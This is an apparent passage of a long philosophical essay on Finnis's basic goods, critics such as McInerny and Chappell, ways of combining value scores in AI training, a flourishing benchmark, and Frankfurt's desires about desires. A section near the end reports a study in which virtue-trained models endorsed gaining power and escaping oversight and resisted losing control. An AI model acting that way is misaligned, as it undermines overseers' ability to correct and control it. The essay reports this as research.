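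The norm against choosing directly against a basic good has the most controversial results. Suppose a kidnapper will release several hostages if you kill an innocent man. According to Finnis, the killing itself does nothing but damage the good of life, and any release would be a separate, later act. You could justify the killing only by saying that the lives saved outweigh the life taken, and Finnis thinks such weighing makes no sense. He concludes that the killing is wrong, however many hostages there are.

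This argument requires more than incommensurability between different goods, because the same good is at stake on both sides. Finnis has to hold that one person's life and five other people's lives also can't be weighed against each other. Yet many people who would refuse to kill the innocent man would send the only lifeboat to five drowning people instead of to one, and it is hard to explain why if the number of lives doesn't matter. And if nobody can weigh these lives, nobody can say that the innocent man's life outweighs the hostages' either. So Finnis has to rely on the idea that there is no reason to do something that in itself only damages a good. A consequentialist will answer that saving the hostages is the reason.

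The norm can't forbid all damage, because every choice neglects something. Someone who becomes a historian won't save the lives she could have saved as a doctor. Tollefsen explains that the theory absolutely forbids only damage that a person intends, as an end or as a means. People may sometimes accept damage as a side effect, if it is fair to do so.

If an assistant writes the student's essay because she asked for it, she misses a chance to learn, but the assistant need not intend her ignorance. If it taught her something false so that she would keep needing its help, it would be acting directly against the good of knowledge. The norm therefore forbids the false lesson, but whether the assistant may write the essay depends on the other requirements. The norm will be difficult to apply to machines, though, because on this theory nobody can tell what an agent intended from the effects alone.

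### The quarrel over Aquinas

Finnis admits that Aquinas arranges the precepts of natural law in three levels, but he thinks this order has no place in ethics. He points out that Aquinas doesn't use it to decide what to do. Life is at the lowest level, for example, yet Aquinas forbids killing even to preserve someone's friendship with God.

McInerny (1980), in *The Principles of Natural Law*, objected that Aquinas does rank the goods. Like Aristotle, Aquinas thinks the best human activity is contemplation, in which the mind understands the highest truths. McInerny suspected that Finnis denied the ranking to stop people from attacking one good for the sake of another. He thought this precaution unnecessary, because a good can serve a higher good without being a mere instrument, and a ranking wouldn't by itself permit anyone to attack the lower goods. People could still have their own priorities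 even if the goods were ranked.

Five years later, in the lecture *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, Finnis (1985) argued that no good on Aquinas's list is highest in the sense that the others are mere means to it, are more dispensable than it, or may be attacked for its sake. This doesn't answer McInerny, who had already said that a ranking needn't make lower goods mere means or permit attacks on them.

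Finnis's other arguments in the lecture are better. He notes that Aquinas thinks people can misuse intellectual virtues but not moral ones, and sometimes calls the moral virtues nobler, so contemplation isn't highest from every point of view. Aquinas puts it first in this life because it anticipates the happiness of heaven, but he also thinks perfect happiness involves justice, friendship and the well-being of the body, so the virtues of an active life anticipate heaven too.

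Finnis concludes that the last end of human life is *integral human fulfilment*, which includes all the goods. He thinks that nobody can reach it in this life, but that it can still guide people as an ideal. In a note, however, he allows that seeing God could be called central to this fulfilment, because it would let people understand what is good about everything else. This view is quite close to McInerny's.

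In *Natural Law and Goodness in Thomistic Ethics*, Coyle (2017) finds a different ranking in Aquinas. On his reading, human happiness consists mainly in virtuous goods such as friendship, charity and justice, and natural goods such as health and knowledge serve them. He thinks Finnis reversed this order by treating the virtues as ways of pursuing natural goods. The two views overlap, since friendship is on Finnis's list, but Coyle would say that a clever, healthy and unjust person lacks what matters most, while Finnis would say that she has some basic goods but pursues them unreasonably.

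Finnis replied to his traditional critics in the second edition of his book. According to *Natural law theory, "new" and old* (2023), he called the divergence a mirage, which arose because he took topics in an unusual order. That may explain some of the disagreement, but he did say in the first edition that ethics should set Aquinas's threefold order aside. McInerny seems to be right about what Aquinas thought, but people who don't share Aquinas's beliefs about God have less reason to agree with him that contemplation ranks first.

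### Two meanings of "ordered goods"

An AI system aligned to "ordered goods" could follow one order for everybody or the order each person has chosen, which are different alignment targets.

Suppose the student's history essay is due the same week as her orchestra's concert. An assistant that uses a fixed ranking, with knowledge above play and beauty, will press her to study. If it uses her own ranking instead, it first has to find out what she has committed herself to. If she means to become a violinist, it should help her pass history in as little time as possible and leave her evenings free.

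Developers could write down a fixed order once, but they would have to justify it to everyone who uses the system. A personal order requires evidence about each user, which goes out of date when she changes her plans. Her nightly picks may not reveal her order. Like preferentism, Finnis's approach requires the system to learn about the individual, but it limits what she can decide, because she can't make ignorance a good even if she puts knowledge near the bottom of her list.

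### Why these goods?

The list can look arbitrary, particularly next to its rivals:

| List | What is on it |
|---|---|
| Aquinas | Life; mating and bringing up young; truth about God; living in society |
| Finnis in 1980 | Life; knowledge; play; aesthetic experience; sociability; practical reasonableness; religion |
| The later school, according to Tollefsen | Life, including health; knowing things and enjoying beauty; doing work or play with skill; friendship; marriage; being at peace with God; being consistent in what one judges, feels and does |
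| John Rawls's "primary goods" | Liberty; opportunity; wealth; self-respect |

Rawls's list differs because he was looking for things that are useful whatever else a person wants, while Finnis was looking for what makes anything worth wanting. The other three lists overlap a lot. Finnis doesn't insist on the number seven and invites readers to divide up the goods differently, but he claims that any other purpose they think of is an aspect of these seven or a combination of them.

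Chappell (2020), in *On not saying more than we know*, doubts that all our purposes reduce to Finnis's seven basic goods. Chappell asks why each individual person or work of art shouldn't count as a basic good, and why Finnis stops at seven instead of reducing them to one, such as flourishing. Pleasure also seems to have as strong a claim as anything on the list, since people do many things simply for pleasure. Finnis might classify eating an ice cream as play or as aesthetic experience. Chappell's general objection to such replies is that a counterexample can usually be fitted into a theory, but this doesn't make the theory's explanation convincing.

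Chappell defended a version of the theory in the 1990s and now rejects systematic moral theories altogether. Such theories use as few principles as possible to derive a verdict from a description of a situation. That works in physics because there is a hidden level of reality to discover, but Chappell sees no reason to expect one beneath the many different things people care about. Ordinary people don't think of their choices as pursuing, respecting or violating basic goods, and what they find worthwhile depends on their time and society, so the list should stay open. Chappell also thinks that "murder is wrong because it violates the good of life" explains very little, since we are surer that murder is wrong than we are of the theory.

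Another of Chappell's criticisms, that the theory treats every action as a means to some objective, is less fair. Chappell asks what someone is trying to achieve when she greets a friend at a railway station. Finnis can reply that she is participating in friendship, which isn't a further result of the greeting. His theory is also less systematic than utilitarianism, since it leaves most of a person's choices to her. But the more it leaves open, the less guidance it gives an assistant. Developers could avoid part of this dispute by using the list as a reminder of things that matter to people, without claiming that it is complete.

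### Marriage and sexual ethics

Finnis holds that sex is right only between a husband and wife, and that contraception and all homosexual acts are wrong. In the 1990s he argued that intercourse of the kind that can produce children unites a married couple and so realises the good of marriage. He thought that other sexual acts give people only an illusion of this union, and that people who engage in them use their bodies merely to get satisfaction.

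Critics such as the political theorist Stephen Macedo asked how this could allow sex between a husband and wife who know they are infertile. Finnis answered that such a couple still performs the kind of act that leads to children in other circumstances. It is hard to see why the kind of act should matter so much when the couple can't conceive, unless one already accepts his view of marriage.

His own 1980 book suggests a more generous view. He wrote there that sexual intercourse can be play, an expression of love or friendship, or an attempt to have a child. A gay couple can clearly share in play and friendship. Chappell adds that people marry for reasons, which suggests that marriage serves other goods and isn't basic. Chappell also suspects that the school's members adjusted the list to get the moral conclusions they wanted.

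Someone can reject these conclusions and keep most of the theory, because the argument against other sexual relationships depends mainly on treating marriage as a separate basic good. But the dispute should worry anyone who plans to give an AI system a list of goods, because one short entry can bring in many disputed moral claims.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Peter Railton argued that something can't be good for a person if it would leave her cold even when she was rational and well informed, because such a good would be alien to her. Suppose the student has excellent teachers and comes to understand the French Revolution thoroughly, but never finds it interesting. Has this knowledge made her life better?

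Finnis partly accepts the objection. He thinks people participate fully in a good only if they experience it as good, but he says that participation without any emotional satisfaction is still worth something. Since he lets people set their own priorities, he can agree that the student should probably spend her time on something else. He and Railton disagree only about whether the history she has already learned does her any good.

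Finnis's view is more plausible for health than for history. A severely depressed man may not care whether he recovers, but treatment is surely good for him. Railton can explain this too, because the man would care if he were thinking clearly. The malnourished women Nussbaum described also came to care about their situation once they saw it differently. To decide between the two views, we need someone who still wouldn't care under the best conditions, and it is hard to know when we have found one. An assistant that sees the student is bored usually can't tell whether history could never interest her or she has only heard dull explanations of it. Either view gives it a reason to try a better explanation before giving up on the subject.

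## Training and testing AI on a list of goods

An assistant gives one reply at a time, and the reply that best promotes one good may do little for another. To train an assistant on a list of goods like Finnis's, developers need to score replies on each good and then decide how to combine the scores.

People could supply the scores by comparing replies on one good at a time. Developers would ask them which reply teaches the student more, and separately which leaves her more time to play, instead of asking which one she prefers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) lists several projects that collect separate feedback this way, for example on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every value its own reward, so each action gets a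 list of numbers instead of one.

Suppose teachers have scored five possible replies to the student on a scale of 0 to 10. The play score reflects how much of her evening a reply leaves free for the orchestra.

| Reply | Knowledge (x) | Play (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions on the set text | 8 | 1 |
| Coaching | 7 | 4 |
| Outline | 6 | 6 |
| Lecture | 6 | 3 |
| Finished essay | 1 | 10 |

### Four ways to combine the scores

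The teachers can agree on every number in this table and still disagree about which reply is best.

| Rule | Formula | What it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w₁x + w₂y | The outline if the weights are equal, the finished essay if play counts double |
| Strict priority of knowledge | A beats B if x is higher for A, or if x is equal and y is higher for A | Hard questions |
| Incomplete order | A beats B if A is at least as good on both scores and better on one | Anything except the lecture |
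| Hard constraint | Maximise y, subject to x ≥ 7 | Coaching |

Most AI training combines scores for different values into a weighted sum. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that this assumes values can compensate for one another, so a high enough score for usefulness can offset a severe safety violation. In the student's case, once play counts double, a free evening makes up for learning almost nothing.

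A weighted sum can also rule out reasonable compromises. If the only possible replies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goods, and the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5. No choice of weights selects the compromise, even though neither extreme beats it on both goods. The assistant could alternate between the extremes and average (5, 5) over many nights, but that doesn't help with a decision she makes only once.

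Hard constraints don't allow this kind of compensation, but they depend heavily on where developers set the threshold. The outline falls one point short, so its advantage in play is ignored. Constraints can also conflict. If the developers also require a play score of at least 5, no reply passes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *LPPG-RL* for methods that treat safety constraints as an unordered set. A priority order avoids it by specifying which requirement to relax.

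### What strict priority costs

If knowledge and play are each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weighted sum can exactly reproduce a strict priority for knowledge. One such sum is 11x + y, where x is the knowledge score and y is the play score. An extra point of knowledge adds 11, and play can add at most 10. So a reply that scores 7 for knowledge and 0 for play gets 77, which beats the 76 for a reply that scores 6 for knowledge and 10 for play.

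This makes the result very sensitive to mistakes in x. Suppose two replies both deserve 7 for knowledge, but one leaves the student no free time and the other leaves her the whole evening. Their correct totals are 77 and 87. If a teacher marks the second reply one point too low for knowledge, its total falls to 76 and the assistant picks the worse reply. A one-point error in knowledge therefore outweighs the full range of scores for play, and teachers could easily make an error of that size on a scale like this.

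Longer lists make this worse. With seven goods in strict order, the top good needs 11⁶ (1,771,561) times the weight of the bottom one. Finer scores don't help. If the teachers mark to two decimal places, the formula becomes 1001x + y, and an error of a hundredth of a point in the knowledge score outweighs the largest possible difference in play.

If the scores x and y can take any value between 0 and 10, no formula can give every pair (x, y) a single real number that reproduces a strict priority order, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s. If such a formula existed, its result would have to rise as y goes from 0 to 10, so each value of x would take up its own stretch of the number line. These stretches couldn't overlap, because a pair with a higher x always ranks higher. Every stretch contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every value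 of x, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions.

Strict priority also breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. A reply scoring (7, 5) is worse than (7, 10) and better than (6, 10), so some gamble between (7, 10) and (6, 10) should be exactly as good as (7, 5). But any chance of getting (6, 10), however small, brings expected knowledge below 7 and makes the gamble worse than (7, 5). In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe this as giving up the Archimedean property, roughly the assumption that nothing is infinitely more important than anything else. They accept this so that an instruction to shut down can outrank whatever task a machine is doing. That seems a sensible use of strict priority, but it is much harder to believe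 that a little knowledge is worth more than any amount of play.

### Training with priorities

Engineers can avoid the single number by keeping the rewards separate during training. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start with all possible policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and narrow them down one reward at a time:

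Πᵢ = the policies in Πᵢ₋₁ whose score on reward i is within εᵢ of the best score any of them achieves.

Π₀ contains every policy, and εᵢ is a tolerance. Setting every εᵢ to zero gives strict priority. Unlike a hard constraint, this method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what score is achievable. If no reply can score more than 6 on knowledge, a rule requiring a 7 can't be met, but it is still possible to choose the replies that score highest.

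Skalse and colleagues prove that a family of their algorithms converges to the right policy under certain conditions. The system has to keep trying every action in every situation, and the tolerance has to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between actions. Developers generally can't know that difference beforehand. The guarantee covers only the final policy, not what the system does while learning.

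A larger tolerance makes strict priority less brittle. If the developers allow a loss of one point of knowledge, the hard questions and coaching both remain eligible, and the assistant chooses coaching because it scores higher on play. But with this tolerance, removing a reply that the assistant would not have given can change its choice. If the hard questions are no longer available, the best knowledge score falls to 7, the outline comes within one point of it, and the assistant switches from coaching to the outline.

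Qiu and colleagues extend the approach to systems whose actions vary continuously, such as setting a steering angle. At each training step, they look for changes that, to a first approximation, make performance on the higher-priority goals no worse. Among these, they choose the one closest to the change that would best serve the lowest-priority goal. They tested the method in a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, which is very different from giving advice.

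Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained a language model of about 30 billion parameters to solve maths problems while prioritising correctness, then quality of reasoning, then brevity. They trained one specialist model for correctness and reasoning and another for brevity. Each time the main model attempts a problem, the method checks the attempt against the three goals in order. The correction comes from the specialist for the first goal the attempt fails to meet, so a wrong answer is never corrected for length. The method also removes any part of a correction that would work against a higher-priority specialist.

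| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.711 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.559 |
| Weighted sum, correctness counting 25 times as much | 0.700 |
| Priority order | 0.745 |

With equal weights, the average answer shrank from about 16,300 tokens (word fragments) to 6,200, and the model got many more problems wrong. Writing less is easier than reasoning better, so this fits an observation in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) that a single combined reward favours whichever goals are easiest to optimise. But averaging the parameters of the two specialists, with double weight on correctness, kept 73% of the possible gain in accuracy.

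With five goals in priority order and four specialists, the model kept about 90% of the possible gains on the top two goals but became slightly worse than the starting model at verifying its reasoning and at reasoning efficiently. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a strict priority order can leave the lower goals neglected. Most of their comparisons also rest on a single training run. Maths suits this method unusually well, because a program can check the answers and everyone agrees that brevity can't make up for a wrong one. Nobody can check friendship this way, and people disagree about whether it should come before knowledge.

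Designers can also easily get a priority order wrong when they turn it into a reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on five primary and four secondary criteria, one point each. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. This rule was meant to stop secondary criteria from diluting the primary ones, but as written it gives 5 points to an idea that meets all nine criteria and 7 points to one that fails two primary criteria and meets all the others.

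### Two careers and one score

Suppose the student is choosing between becoming a violinist and becoming a history teacher. She has thought about both for months and prefers neither. Then the orchestra raises its offer by £500 a year. She would rather have the violin job with the raise than without it, but she still has no preference between the better-paid violin job and teaching.

If she had thought the two careers equally good, the raise would have decided her choice. It didn't, so she must find them incomparable rather than equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains this test, which philosophers call the small-improvement argument. A minority of philosophers think that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and that she just can't tell. Wang disagrees, because such choices can stay hard even when people know exactly what each option would bring.

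No single reward score can represent her attitude. Call the violin job V, the same job with the raise V+, and teaching T. She has no preference between V and T, or between V+ and T, so all three must have the same score. But she prefers V+ to V, so V+ must score higher. Any scoring function must therefore either give the raise no value or rank teaching above or below at least one of the violin jobs, which adds a preference she doesn't have. An assistant that maximises a score with that added preference will recommend one career because of it.

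Collecting more comparisons won't fix this if people have to pick a winner every time. Benavoli and colleagues show that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational in the machine's training data, because she may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. The questionnaire would then have caused her inconsistency by forcing her to choose.

The incomplete order in the student's table doesn't have this problem, but it leaves too many choices undecided, including the one between the finished essay and the hard questions. Wang gives a more extreme example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option is better in every respect, since only the second includes cake. An algorithm that eliminates only options that are worse in every respect will therefore keep both, so it can't distinguish this easy choice from a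 hard one.

Wang suggests using several reward models that weigh the goods slightly differently, within the range that people find reasonable. One option beats another only if it scores higher in every model. Suppose knowledge gets 50% of the weight in one model and 70% in another. The outline scores 6 in both, while coaching scores 5.5 in the first and 6.1 in the second. The outline scores higher than the other three replies in both models, so the system can discard those and treat the choice between the outline and coaching as hard. A small improvement to the outline still wouldn't make it score higher than coaching in both models, which is the right result for incomparable options.

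This rule seems the most promising for an assistant with many goods to serve, although Wang hasn't tested it and expects it to be slower and more expensive. It has two weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the range of weights, and that choice determines which decisions count as hard. The assistant also still needs a way to proceed when the models disagree. A self-driving car can't stop to consult its passenger about every hard choice, but an assistant can usually describe both options to the student and let her decide. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that methods like these defer the weighing of values without eliminating it. That is true, but deferring it is useful if it leaves the weighing to the person whose life is affected.

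### Which rule fits which theory

A weighted sum suits utilitarians, who think everything valuable has a common measure. Strict priority, with contemplation at the top, is the closest match for a ranked reading of Aquinas such as McInerny's, but it is still a poor one. McInerny thinks lower goods serve higher ones, which doesn't imply, as strict priority does, that the smallest gain in understanding is worth any loss of health. A student who followed that rule would study until her health failed and she could no longer study.

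An incomplete order with constraints fits Finnis better, because he denies that the goods have a ranking and forbids choosing directly against any of them. The student's own plan of life could then supply the weights, or a range of weights. But Finnis's constraints apply to what someone intends, whereas a rule like x ≥ 7 applies to how much of a good results. A lesson meant to mislead the student is forbidden even if she learns a great deal on balance. An engineer can implement "never deceive the user" as a ban on certain replies, but deciding which replies to ban requires judging the assistant's reasons.

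A range of weights like Wang's also fits the Aristotelian view that Ober and Tasioulas defend in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They hold that there are many different goods, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, which can't all be measured on one scale. They infer that an ethical question often has a limited range of acceptable answers instead of one best answer. For example, two judges might balance mercy against deterrence differently when sentencing the same person, and both sentences could be reasonable, while a third could still be plainly wrong. Ober and Tasioulas reject Aristotle's own preference for a life of contemplation because it doesn't fit the variety of goods his theory recognises.

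They criticise Stuart Russell for assuming that morality consists in satisfying preferences as far as possible. But they offer developers no training method and doubt that rules or calculations could replace practical wisdom. They want AI to be an "intelligent tool" that people use to exercise their own abilities, and propose a qualified right to have a human make certain decisions. On this approach, the student's assistant should help her write, and it matters less whether anyone can calculate the best possible reply.

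### Lists for developers

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, propose five values for AI systems: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They find all five in Aristotle, in Confucius and in Aquinas's discussion of the three levels of human nature. They also find all but truth stated explicitly in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

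Their main argument doesn't depend on any of these authorities. They argue that if humanity pursued the opposite of any one of the values, it would die out, leaving nobody to value anything. This is a good reason to want AI systems not to undermine these things. But it shows only that the five are necessary for human life to continue, not that they are what makes life good. Education, for example, is on the list because societies need to replace their experts, but for Aquinas and Finnis, knowledge would be worth having even if it did nothing for survival. The argument also can't justify adding play or beauty unless humanity would die out without them.

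Hou and Green think survival has to come before flourishing, but they also describe the five values as a network in which even survival depends on truth. So it would be a mistake to implement them as a strict priority order, which would require giving up any amount of education for the tiniest reduction in the risk of extinction.

The values are meant for groups, and an individual needn't pursue all of them, so the list is better suited to deciding what AI systems must not do to a society than to advising one student. Their proponents accept that the values are too abstract to train on directly. Developers would first have to turn them into intermediate principles and then into specific rules. Most of the disagreements would arise at that stage, because people who all value education can still disagree about whether an assistant should write students' essays.

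Laukkonen and colleagues propose a more ambitious goal, positive alignment, which they define as developing AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing, in ways that vary with context and that users help to define. They compare it to positive psychology, which studies what makes people thrive as well as what makes them ill. They think developers should work towards it at every stage of training, starting with the text a model learns from. For later stages, they suggest separate rewards for traits such as honesty and helpfulness, and data from interactions that last much longer than a single conversation.

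Their paper is a research agenda, so it reports no experiment showing that a model trained this way does people more good. It also doesn't choose between theories of well-being, and proposes combining pleasure, satisfied desire, objective goods and virtue. That may be wise for a research programme with many collaborators, but it leaves open what a model should do when these conflict, as they do for the student every night.

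One of their suggestions, which would help with her case, is to count a task as a success only if the assistant helps someone finish it and also builds the skills she needs to do it herself next time. An assistant that wrote the essay for her would normally fail this standard, while one that coached her well could pass. Developers could check whether she had gained the skills by giving her a similar essay to write without the assistant.

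### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that scores models on seven goods: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The technology company Gloo directed the work.

The first five come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He chose things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake, which is close to Finnis's idea of a basic good. He treats financial stability as a means of sustaining the others. Gloo and the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture, added faith as a seventh dimension. VanderWeele had classed religious community as a route to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Finnis would include religion but not financial stability.

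The benchmark has 1,229 questions. Going by the shares that Hilliard and colleagues list, about 70% have a fixed correct answer, and most of these come from existing exams and tests. In the rest, a model gives advice in its own words, for example to someone who has accidentally damaged a neighbour's property. AI judges, including GPT-4o mini, play experts such as financial professionals and score the advice by answering 25 weighted yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is actionable. Harmful advice loses 100 points, and the maximum total is 32.5. The benchmark then sets negative totals to 0 and rescales the rest to a maximum of 100.

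Judges also score answers on dimensions other than the one the question is about. If a model answers a question about retirement savings by suggesting a talk with the family, the relationships judge may score that answer too. Each dimension's final score combines the scores for its objective questions, for advice on that dimension, and for answers to questions about other dimensions.

Hilliard and colleagues combine scores with the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A model that scores 90, 90 and 30 on three dimensions has an arithmetic mean of 70, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 90 × 90 × 30, or about 62. A model that scores 70 on all three gets 70 either way, so the geometric mean ranks a balanced model above an uneven one with the same arithmetic mean. A zero on any dimension makes the whole score zero.

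A geometric mean makes it harder for models to make up for poor performance on one dimension with excellence on another, but it doesn't prevent this, as Hilliard and colleagues think it does. If the model raises one of its 90s to 100 while its 30 falls to 27, the product is still 243,000 and its overall score stays the same. A geometric mean ranks models exactly as a sum of the logarithms of their scores would, so it is still a weighted sum, with a heavier penalty for low scores.

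Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100, and a small version of Meta's Llama scored lowest, with 44. No model reached 90, the threshold for good alignment, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. The average score was 81 for finances and 35 for faith.

### Does it measure goods or opinions?

The objective questions mostly test a model's knowledge of a subject. A model earns points for health by answering questions on anatomy and nutrition, for meaning by answering academic philosophy questions, and for faith by answering questions about world religions. This knowledge helps an adviser, but someone who knows a lot about anatomy can still give terrible health advice.

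The character questions ask which of two acts are clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". Guessing among the four possible answers would score about 25%, but 11 of the 28 models scored lower. GPT-4o mini got 6% on these questions but 85% for its advice about character. The two scores seem unlikely to measure the same good. The format of the questions may be confusing some models.

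The faith scores depend heavily on the judges. o3's faith score of 43 combines 74 for its knowledge of religions, 43 for its advice on faith, and 25 for answers to other questions that the faith judge considered relevant. Without the faith dimension, o3's overall score would rise from 72 to about 78. So models fall below the threshold partly because of a dimension that Gloo and Barna added, which is scored mostly by AI judges using a rubric that Hilliard and colleagues wrote. Other people could reasonably leave faith out, or include it but disagree about what good advice on it sounds like.

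The other dimensions have better support. Surveys in many countries suggest that most people want health, friends and a sense of purpose. But that is evidence about what people want, so a preferentist can accept it as easily as a natural law theorist can. Showing that these things are good even for people who don't want them would require a philosophical argument, which a benchmark can't provide.

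Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They plan to compare the AI judges with human experts, and they say that the test may favour Western ideas of well-being and that only a study over time could show whether people who follow a model's advice actually flourish. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly argue that tests built on single questions can't show whether an assistant helps someone grow or makes her dependent on it. For example, the student's assistant might give excellent advice about study habits on a benchmark but still write her essay every night.

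For now, the benchmark is most useful for finding specific weaknesses, such as poor financial advice. The overall score is less informative because it depends on which dimensions are on the list and how the AI judges interpret them. Training a model to raise the score would carry the same risk as training on thumbs-up ratings, except that the model might learn to please AI judges instead of users.

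### When the flourishing is the AI's own

Training an AI to support human goods is different from training it to pursue goods of its own. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) studied the second kind of training in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. They trained models on three sets of principles: one for a virtuous agent, based on Aristotle's account of how rational agents flourish; one for a subordinate agent that takes its goals from people; and one for a generic helpful and harmless assistant.

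The virtuous models were the most likely to endorse statements about gaining power, improving themselves or escaping human oversight. In simulated workplaces, they also resisted more than the subordinate models did when people tried to reduce their control. The subordinate models were the most willing to help with harmful requests, such as spreading misinformation. Del Pinal and colleagues count these dispositions as existential risks because of the danger they would pose in a far more capable system, rather than in these models.

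The result partly reflects the principles they chose. Their virtuous agent values its own autonomy and self-worth, so its objection to being overruled isn't surprising. An assistant could care about the student's knowledge and friendships without valuing its own autonomy or self-worth. But developers who tell a model to be "wise and virtuous" need to make clear whose good it should serve.

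## Desires about desires

Developers who train an assistant on a list of goods have to justify the list to people who never agreed to it. Harry Frankfurt's account of desire, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), suggests a standard that each person supplies for herself. Gary Watson reprinted the paper in his collection *Free Will* (1982).

### Three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as write an essay, and a second-order desire is a desire about another desire, such as the student's wish to enjoy writing. Frankfurt thinks that many animals have first-order desires and that some may deliberate, but that only humans seem to ask whether they want the desires they have.

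Frankfurt uses "will" narrowly, for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. To show how this differs from wanting to have a desire, he imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to know what their craving feels like. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it. He may arrange things so that he can't.

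Frankfurt then compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the craving:

- **The unwilling addict** hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. It never does.
- **The wanton** may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one wins. He can reason well about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to want it.
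- **The willing addict** is delighted with his craving. If it began to fade, he would try to bring it back.

All three take the drug every time, so a reward model trained on their choices would learn the same thing about each. But Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict can truly say that he takes the drug against his will, because he has sided with his desire not to take it. On Frankfurt's view, the willing addict takes it of his own free will, even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

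Frankfurt reserves the word "person" for beings with second-order volitions, and calls those with desires but no such volitions "wantons". MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on his essay call this use of "person" a bit stipulative, since we would presumably still call an adult wanton a person. Alignment doesn't depend on how we use the word, but most of us are wantons about most of our desires, which is a practical problem. Someone who wants an ice cream usually has no opinion about whether she wants to want it, so an assistant looking for her endorsement would find none and would have to go by her choice.

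The student has an opinion about her desires, since she wants to become someone who enjoys writing, but this may not be a second-order volition. Frankfurt points out that you can't want a desire to move you unless you already have it, and she could wish she enjoyed writing without having any desire to write tonight. She chose coaching twice, which is some evidence that she has such a desire, but it doesn't show that she wants that desire to move her on the other eight nights. She may just be hoping to change one day. An assistant would be reading too much into her remark if it took it as an instruction to withhold tonight's essay.

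Even so, people who disagree about the good can easily accept this standard. The unwilling addict objects to his own craving, so nobody has to convince him that health is a basic good. If another student is happy to have a machine write her essays, and happy to be like that, Frankfurt doesn't object. He says that second-order volitions needn't be moral, and that people can form them capriciously, without serious thought. But that makes it less clear why anyone should defer to the standard.

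### Rankings of rankings

Decision theorists write "A ≻ B" for "she prefers A to B". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually take A and B to be states of the world, expressed as sentences or propositions. That she prefers the essay to coaching is also a state of the world, so she can have preferences about that too. Richard Jeffrey used this idea in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974). If E is the essay and C is coaching, the student's attitudes are:

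E ≻ C

(C ≻ E) ≻ (E ≻ C)

She prefers the essay, but she would prefer to prefer coaching. This isn't a contradiction, because one line compares the two options and the other compares preferences between them. If E is taking the drug and C is refraining, both lines also describe the unwilling addict. The wanton has only the preference for the drug, and the willing addict prefers to have that preference.

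In the 1970s Amartya Sen proposed *meta-rankings*, which compare whole rankings instead of preferences between two options. Suppose the student considers three rankings she might have:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her ranking now | Essay | Outline | Coaching |
| The keen writer's | Coaching | Outline | Essay |
| The compromise | Outline | Coaching | Essay |

She would most like to have the keen writer's ranking, then the compromise, then her own. If she can't learn to love coaching, she would still see a preference for outlines as progress, which a single pair of options couldn't express. But a complete meta-ranking would be too long to produce, because ten options can be put in 3,628,800 orders, even without ties. People could compare only a few of the rankings they might have.

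If the student's preferences matter only because they determine what she picks, she should be glad that she prefers the essay, because a preference for coaching would make her pick coaching, which she now thinks is worse. So her wish to prefer coaching makes sense only if she is thinking about something besides tonight's options, such as the next ten years of evenings or the kind of person she is becoming. Jeffrey and Sen give us notation for recording that wish, but we need a theory of valuing to explain what the wish is based on.

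### Wanting and valuing

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. Conditions are ideal when we have full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which roughly means imagining in detail what it would be like.

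On this view the student already values being a keen writer, because she wants to want to write. But she could be wrong about its value. She might no longer want to want to write once she properly imagined the abandoned drafts and the evenings alone, as well as the pleasure of getting a paragraph right. In that case, being a keen writer wouldn't be a value for her. Frankfurt's essay has no comparable test for second-order desires that come from ignorance.

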